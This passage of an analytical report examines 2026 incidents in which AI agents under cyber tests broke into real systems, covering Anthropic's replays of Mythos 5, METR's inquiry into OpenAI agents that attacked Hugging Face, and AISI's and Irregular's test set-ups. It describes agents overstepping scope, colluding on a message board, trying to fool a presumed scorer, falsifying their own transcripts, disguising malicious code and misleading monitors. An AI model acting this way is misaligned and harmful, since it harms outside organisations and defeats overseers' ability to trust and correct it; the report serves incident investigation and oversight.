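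The result for the internal research model undercut the most hopeful part of the July report. Anthropic had reported there that its most recent model stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. In the replays, this model usually carried on from the same point. Anthropic adds that a small chance of stopping can add up over a long run. If the model had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. But if a model that has carried on once is more likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

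The fading effect of the reminder suggests that the longer a model carries on, the more likely it is to continue. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw it in all three incidents it studied in depth. The October analyses of the British incident support this. According to XenoSpectrum's summary, recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but attacks that had begun almost never stopped. Test designers therefore have reason to put warnings close to the risky action and repeat them. Offering a way to quit also helps. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a penalty-free way to end a broken task, the model quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

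Every replay starts with the hours of behaviour recorded before the chosen point, including whatever had already gone wrong, and the model tends to continue that behaviour. A rate of 45% is therefore the chance that Mythos 5 continues from that particular history. It doesn't measure how often the model would get into such a position from a fresh start, and taking more samples from the same point wouldn't measure that either.

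Few people can repeat these experiments. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's reading of it, but replaying it requires access to the model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. Anthropic does not offer the internal research model to customers.

### How the diagnosis changed

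In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (The harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Anthropic thought the models had arguably been reasonable to treat what they found as simulated, since they had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. By 31 August, it still thought the test set-up had contributed, but it had also identified two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment is mostly about those two problems, under the names biased reasoning and recklessness.

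AISI's researchers had been more cautious in August, saying they did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The first evidence for biased reasoning comes from fresh copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic showed them each tool result from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, whereas during the incident the model clearly described new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap isn't due to bias. Nobody had asked the model the question during the incident, and a model that has just read that it has no internet access has a decent reason to expect a simulation. The comparison therefore doesn't separate bias from ordinary use of context.

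Other results are harder to reconcile with honest reporting, because an honest estimate should not depend on who will read it or whether it is convenient. In follow-up questions, Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%. These percentages are rough because the wording of the questions also affected the answers.

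Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal activity with tools that translate it into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested that the surroundings were real. These tools can make things up, and Anthropic treats the results as weak support. The replays in which the model's behaviour stayed the same when its belief changed are better grounds for the new diagnosis, because they don't require anyone to know what the model believed. They support recklessness more directly than they support bias.

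Anthropic looked for a cause in training but found no single one. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first version's training included tasks that rewarded accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked the way. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that dropping those tasks was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

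Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been configured to be offline, as intended. It also maintains that the models never pursued a goal beyond the assigned task and never tried to hide what they had done. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, described the model in the January case as "fundamentally confused" and acting on a mistaken view of the world. That description fits the January case better than the Mythos 5 case, and Anthropic has not yet replayed the January transcript.

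In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document describing the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It gives the incident disclosures as a reason for the greater uncertainty.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of a test

Developers can also have a newer model continue an older model's transcript, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. When replayed from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. In all these replays, the model has to treat a history it did not produce as its own, which may make it easier for the model to object.

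Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and ran the models in them from the start. In a broken capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way, which was true of the simulations but not of the real incidents.

The same problem became public in the October analyses of the British incident. Anthropic and AISI used different methods, but XenoSpectrum reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model and newer models far less aggressive. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may be part of the reason. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

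When a model recognises a test, the result can be biased in either direction. In Anthropic's September simulations, the newer models did harm only after concluding that nothing was real, so the simulations may overstate what they would do to a real company. AISI worries about the opposite effect, that a model will behave better if it suspects an examiner is watching. Correcting for both requires knowing which effect is larger, and that may vary by model and by test.

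More realistic tests should help, but they don't remove the doubt. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), an earlier AISI paper, describes a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. It still lists models' awareness of evaluation among its limitations.

The best evidence for Anthropic's explanation comes from a more controlled comparison. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from halfway through training and continued training it with more of the tasks that reward accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. Both were tested on the same twelve scenarios, so differences between the tests can't explain the gap. But the extra training tasks resemble the scenarios, since both give a model a blocked task and a tempting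 way round it. The training could therefore have taught the model to recognize such set-ups as well as to behave better in them. Records of ordinary work would be less affected by this problem. Anthropic now monitors nearly all internal use of its agents after the fact, and most of the tasks in that use are real.

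## Outside researchers inside the company

Anthropic designed, ran and graded the replays that helped change its own diagnosis. Outsiders can check that kind of work only if the company lets them in. OpenAI let three researchers in for six days in the summer of 2026 to study how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. METR has since agreed to a second inquiry, at Anthropic, with more time and wider access.

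### The terms at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. According to an article in The Indian Express, they could study the agents' logs only inside OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
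2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together?
7. Did the ExploitGym benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI requested the question about the benchmark, while the others resemble questions that METR had already published in its proposal for incident inquiries. OpenAI's question was fair, though it could be seen as an attempt to shift blame onto the people who built the test. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate by ExploitGym's authors that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, yet OpenAI's models had solved all but 22% of the tasks at least once. If the estimate is about right, the models had probably received credit for some tasks that have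 no legitimate solution.

The researchers' scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. They also could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

These exclusions also weakened the answers to the questions that were still in scope. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why agents that reached the message board so readily took instructions from others there. Because training was out of scope, the investigators could only report the remark.

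OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The researchers saw one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical steps from those days. OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the 27 June alert. The alert fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered the staff's decision.

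The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they requested data and OpenAI's staff assembled it. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how staff had assembled the data. METR took no payment, which is its usual policy, but OpenAI gave the team free credits to use its models, and the team estimates it used about $400,000 worth. The credits paid only for the analysis, so they probably gave the team little incentive to be lenient with OpenAI. However, few outsiders could have afforded the same work without the company's help.

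The most damaging restriction was probably that the investigators could not use the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, which the company deactivated and encrypted after the incident. By OpenAI's account, its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access was a reasonable security measure, but it ruled out the replays that Anthropic found so informative. Although the investigators could read what the agents had written about their reasons, they could not change a line of a transcript and see whether the agents still attacked.

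### Three visits and a changing picture

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice, each time after they submitted a draft explaining that their data was too incomplete.

| Visit | Data | What the researchers could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board at first; later about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board | They could draw no confident conclusions |
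| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full board | They understood the main kinds of message and the agents' reasoning about ethics, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, for a total of about 1,300 | They could reconstruct the order of events and the agents' large joint projects, and had discovered the falsified records |

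The full board contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share them. After reassembling the fragments, the researchers counted more than 70,000 messages and files from the period they were studying.

During the second visit, the researchers took a random sample of messages and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for only three of the fifteen messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI's staff had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so that 30% was not a random sample. For the third visit, OpenAI instead supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from those dates that mentioned the main message board. By the researchers' own tests, this set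 covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra transcripts corrected some basic misunderstandings. The researchers had often seen the word "PHASEONE" in the messages and assumed it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to one agent that had issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Only then did they also discover that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. Cotra told reporters that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they had understood how the agents organised themselves only on the last day.

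If the inquiry had ended on schedule, its main result would have been a statement by three experts that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could publicly describe the scope and terms of their work. This may have given them some leverage, because a company that wants credit for openness has reason to avoid such a statement. On 3 August the researchers proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because assembling the data would have taken substantial extra time. On 14 August, after the sampling test had shown how much was missing, OpenAI agreed to most of a similar request.

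### What the researchers found

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack, largely because they were mistaken about how OpenAI would grade them.

Within about four hours of the first message, agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it. They did not submit those answers right away because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days trying to find out how this scorer worked and how to fool it, and they went into Hugging Face mostly to look for clues. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

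The agents gave other reasons too. In a short summary of the report, Wijk and colleagues mention that some wanted solutions to particular tasks and others wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. Hugging Face had guessed that the agents came to steal test solutions, which was true of some agents but was not the main explanation.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's project. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

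Ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. In one case, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had found the working Hugging Face credentials that started the intrusion. The researchers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried.

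The researchers' evidence also shows that the attack was already much weaker when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the agents had stopped running at the same time, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven of the agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an unidentified external process killed the runs. OpenAI presumably has records that would explain why so many of its runs ended together, so it is odd that the question is still open.

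The inquiry partly fills a gap in OpenAI's own report, which omits the prompt. According to the researchers, the instructions made clear that each agent should use only one specified flaw to break into its target, and warned that any other approach would fail the task. So OpenAI had set at least one clear limit, and the agents discussed it at length while looking for ways around it. The warning may also have strengthened the agents' belief that a scorer checked for cheating.

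### AI agents as readers

The three researchers could not have read all this material themselves in six days, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes). They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed large groups of sub-agents. OpenAI raised the researchers' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also let them switch off the safety filters, which had initially hindered their work. Other companies' filters had also hindered Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the attack.

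The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers could check only part of them. The researchers ran twelve searches across the final set of transcripts, each for one type of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to mislead people. They had too little time on the last visit to use much of the results from three of these searches.

Some of the agents' errors were plain mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers think a careful person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such errors, but that an inquiry on this scale would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

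The analysis agents' credulity was harder to correct. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was often swayed by the reasoning it was supposed to examine. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. The researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had perhaps made the behaviour sound too concerning. One of its reasons was that other agents on the board had approved the change. Mythos 5's reasoning had misled Anthropic's monitor in much the same way.

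GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice for reading the transcripts because it had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of it lying to them, but they cannot rule that out. They add that reading these transcripts could have made the idea of colluding with other agents more prominent to the model. The only analysis models they name are OpenAI's. Another developer's model could have checked a sample of the transcripts, although OpenAI might not have agreed to share them with a competitor.

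Some findings depend more on the AI readers than others. The number of messages comes mainly from counting and reassembling entries on the board. The figure of 700 attackers required a model to judge what counted as taking part, but breaking into another company's servers leaves fairly obvious traces. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much less reliable, because it depends on how a credulous AI reader interpreted the agents' intentions. Even the dedicated search for falsified records missed at least one agent that had falsified some, so the true share is probably somewhat higher than the reported 7%.

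### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact non-public information from any part of the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues begin by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the text. A statement like this lets investigators warn readers that something important is missing without revealing what it is. Readers still have to trust the investigators, rather than the company, to judge what was important.

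The most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' reasoning. The private version that went to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. A paraphrase is a poor substitute when the question is what an agent meant. The researchers left out one passage, in which an agent considered whether a new trick would work on the scorer, because they had not chosen it as one of the thirty and were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

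OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, information that an inquiry into causes would need. A smaller loss came from the researchers writing parts of the report after leaving the premises, when they could no longer check the transcripts. They admit they lost track of which agent wrote one of the passages they describe.

Besides redacting material, OpenAI gave feedback on the drafts, and the researchers responded by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The opening statement covers only what OpenAI took out, so readers can't tell how much these other edits changed the report.

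In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for volunteering this, but they do not identify the judgment calls. Any effect is more likely to be in the report's tone, or in what the researchers chose not to pursue, than in its figures. Cotra was blunter in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

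### The critics and METR's own standard

One critic was Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research and a colleague of one of the investigators. He said in the article carried by The Indian Express that the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. The agreement excluded that attack, which continued after 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

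Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, was not persuaded by the intellectual property argument against outside access. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the companies behind them also want to protect their secrets.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, complained that the company can run a swarm of agents with no oversight, requirements or licence. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said he could not know whether the incident was unprecedented because reporting is voluntary for companies. Both were criticising the lack of regulation, not the researchers' work. But the inquiry also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, since the company could have refused it or ended it after two days.

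OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and promised to use what it had learned to better support future independent investigations. The researchers described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and thought it very valuable that the company had invited outsiders in while it was still conducting its own investigation.

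METR proposes a more precise standard, under which companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder reported it, with the access the team had at OpenAI.

| What METR proposed | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
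| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct incidents | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, from the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
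| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Out of scope |
| An assessment of whether the planned remedies address the causes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August |

METR's proposal also allows for narrower first inquiries that establish basic facts quickly. The work at OpenAI succeeded as one of these. Within about five weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, the researchers had corrected the public explanation of the agents' motive and revealed a degree of coordination that outsiders had not known about. As a full inquiry, the work would be badly incomplete because it left out the root-cause analysis. OpenAI published its own findings about how training may have encouraged the behaviour, but the researchers had no remit to check them and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

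### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

On 31 August Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR. In September it announced a signed agreement whose terms address several weaknesses of the work at OpenAI. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help it judge whether the incidents belong to a wider pattern. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but it could refuse to extend the review beyond the first eight weeks because any extension requires both sides to agree.

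The inquiry covers the four incidents in Irregular's test environments, including the January case, which Anthropic has examined least. Based on Anthropic's description, it does not seem to include the British test in which Mythos 5 attacked real developers.

Preparing for METR had already led to the discovery of the January case. An outside inquiry can therefore be useful even before the outsiders start work, because the company has to review its records again with a different purpose.

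Anthropic based its diagnosis of biased reasoning and recklessness mainly on its own reading of the transcripts, supplemented by replays and other experiments it designed. METR can read the transcripts independently, and if it can also run the models, it could repeat the replays with different graders and wording. With access to training records, it could also examine Anthropic's suspicion that dropping certain training tasks helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

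METR does not seem to have published any findings about the incidents by early November, when the first eight weeks would have ended if they began with the announcement. On 5 November it published a report from inside Anthropic about how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that that report was separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

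METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is still relevant because of its redactions. The researchers explain that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

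On 15 October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* had reported narrower limits, under which METR could publish assessments, including those of incidents, without prior approval and with only limited redactions. It is unclear which terms will apply to the incident inquiry. Redactions may matter less there because Anthropic has already published the full Mythos 5 transcript and much of its own analysis. Findings about training would be most at risk of being redacted, since that is where a developer has the strongest commercial reason for secrecy.

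## Examining the evaluators and contractors

All four incidents that METR is investigating at Anthropic took place in test environments that Irregular built. Anthropic has promised METR access to its transcripts and employees, but its description of the agreement doesn't mention Irregular's staff or records. The transcripts show what a model did once it was online, but it could get online because of how Irregular set up the machines and what Anthropic and Irregular had told each other beforehand.

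The same difficulty will come up often, because many of the known incidents happened during tests. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audited incident reports and found twelve cases from evaluations and only one from deployment. Internal tests accounted for six more, and in another three, agents reached public services from training or evaluation environments. Tests leave full transcripts that can be searched later, so the count probably understates incidents in ordinary use. But evaluators also run models with safeguards off, often on their own computers, and an inquiry that examines only the developer will miss what those computers recorded.

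### One contractor and four developers

Anthropic's search had found three break-ins by Friday 24 July, and it told Irregular about them the following Monday. According to Anthropic, neither company had known that the test machines were connected to the internet. Irregular then reviewed its logs and found that other customers' models had done much the same thing. It told OpenAI on 29 July, according to a post by OpenAI (2026) about outside evaluations. Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July.

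| Developer | When its models broke in | When it learned of this | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and between April and July | By 24 July, from its own search; August for the January case | 30 July; 9 September for the January case |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

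Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) drew attention to the delay in disclosure. Google confirmed its cases only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reported that Google's Gemini model had got into three companies' systems, once by guessing a password and twice with credentials it found in public repositories. Google told the authorities but made no announcement. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), it thought none was necessary because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped each time.

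That is a weak reason for silence, since the model was already inside the companies' systems when it stopped. Anthropic had been similarly reassured in July when its internal research model stopped, until its replays suggested that the model had done so by luck. Google's statement doesn't show whether Gemini stopped for a more reliable reason.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor's side. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data. They checked whether the name was in use, but missed a little-known real domain that matched it. Models from several customers then attacked that domain. So the same organisation was apparently the victim in several of the developers' disclosures, and anyone who adds up their figures may count it more than once. Nobody has published a combined list of victims,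 and Irregular is probably the only party that could write one.

Irregular traces the whole issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and maintains that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic reported that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. The test Irregular describes fits Opus 4.7's attack on a company with the same name as its target, but it doesn't obviously fit the cases where Mythos 5 published a malicious package and where the internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach its own. Irregular may mean that one faulty network setting caused all of them, but that would be a fault in the environment rather than in one scenario. An examiner could settle this quickly with a list of the scenarios and the network settings for each.

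Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, and Meta blamed Irregular alone. OpenAI and Google avoided saying whose mistake it was. OpenAI referred to a misconfiguration in the testing environment, and Google to a bug there, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026). None of the four developers has published its contract with Irregular, so outsiders can't check whether any contract required the machines to be offline, or who had to confirm that they were.

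Irregular wants a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions and agreeing them with the customer, which suggests that the existing documentation was sparse. It also argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access. Perhaps Irregular's engineers left the connection open for that reason while Anthropic assumed it was closed, though neither company has said so. Anthropic is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is sensible for an engineering team but doesn't help anyone trying to learn who failed to do what.

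Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. If that figure covers every case, the seven Claude runs alone would require more than 70,000 simulations, but Irregular gives no total. It also thinks the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the domain's security was so poor that most leading models could easily break in. That may be true of the models' skill, but it is less convincing as a claim about their behaviour, given how differently Anthropic's models responded in replays of the incidents.

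The contractor, Irregular, timed its account to follow its customers' public comments. The summary of its post refers to "all relevant customers", but a later passage refers only to "some of the relevant parties". Irregular knew in late July that four developers were involved, but the public did not find out until September.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designed and ran its own test, so it could not hold a contractor responsible for what happened. To compare an existing simulated network with a new one, AISI had seven models attack them in 122 runs. It had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

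| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, the one that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

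On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If it had used an ordinary connection, the alert might have come later or not at all, because nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself.

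AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Willison (2026) was surprised to find no network restrictions at all, and thought that with the classifiers off as well, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. An examiner would want to know why this one was an exception and who had approved it, which AISI doesn't explain in its public summary of the incident.

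In this case it was AISI that had the transcripts, and the developers had to wait for them. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before publishing. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that it had not yet reviewed its own model's transcripts, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In one of its two unsanctioned actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. OpenAI could not have traced the token to its source from its own model's transcript, and only AISI had both agents' transcripts.

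### Who examines a government evaluator

So far AISI has mostly examined itself. It published a detailed technical report a week after the alert and a second study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), in November. For the second study, its researchers had full access to the chain of thought of every model they analysed, and they simulated tool results so that no model acted on the real internet. This work is about why and how often models overstep. It could not show whether AISI's managers had received warnings about open internet access or how they had weighed the risk.

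The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so a departmental review would still be the government examining its own staff. The developers know the models best, but they have an obvious interest in blaming an incident on the test rather than the model. Shepparton News reported that AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements, so it also depends on the developers' goodwill.

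AISI said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, and that the two were still settling the scope. METR would be well qualified to read the transcripts, but answering questions about AISI's own decisions would require internal messages, risk approvals and interviews with officials. If the review covers only the agents, as it did at OpenAI, AISI will be left to answer those questions itself.

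People outside AISI have some evidence of their own. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, and the maintainer saw the malicious proposal directly. AISI and GitHub have since removed material that the agent left on the site. Removing it was right for the sake of other users, but unless GitHub kept copies, the public now has less evidence for checking AISI's account.

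### The investigators' own security

METR would be a valuable target for anyone who wanted developers' secrets. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own, both caused by people rather than by agents under test.

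In March an intruder stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models from a researcher's personal cloud machine. A fault in an AI-written app had silently disabled the login. Over three weeks the intruder used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of model time and produce many odd error messages. Because the credits were free, no bill or spending limit alerted METR either.

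In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. At about the same time, METR accidentally made a database of unpublished results reachable through its public transcript viewer. The database was meant to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model outputs. After a tip-off about the attackers, METR took nearly all its public services offline, but it restored the viewer a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually reported it. METR found no indication that the attackers had discovered the flaw or read any non-public data. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

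METR showed the post to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor wording changes in response.

METR also reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a fuller update but did not give the number of runs or the search method. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in, so an initial scan with no published method provides little reassurance, even from an organisation with METR's expertise.

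### What an examination should cover

An examiner should begin with the exact instructions the model received and find out who wrote them. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Irregular adds that the instructions in its test gave the target's name and internal addresses. AISI's prompt was more specific. According to OpenAI, it identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. But the law firm Pinsent Masons noted from the technical report that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

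Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. If such a claim is false, the model has to work out what its testers would have wanted. Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task can be solved. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed. Other agents overstepped their limits even with correct instructions, so an examiner who finds a good prompt still has to check the containment.

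The examiner needs the network settings as they were during the run and any record of changes to them. A diagram of the intended design would have shown nothing wrong at Irregular if the designers believed the machines were offline. Anthropic wants evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for a way out under close human supervision. Irregular adds that evaluators need to keep rechecking fictional names, because people register new domains all the time. The examiner also needs to know about any connections between runs. In all seven of the multi-agent incidents that *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* examined, the agents had improvised a shared channel that the designers had not intended.

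Monitoring is harder to assess, because a cyber evaluation is full of activity that would look like an attack anywhere else. According to Irregular, most existing tools flag the legitimate moves as well. Anthropic's answer is to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can tell an attack on the practice target from an attack on someone else. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping network records and transcripts good enough to reveal a breach of scope promptly. An examiner can test the evaluator's monitor by running it over the recorded incident and seeing when it raises an alarm.

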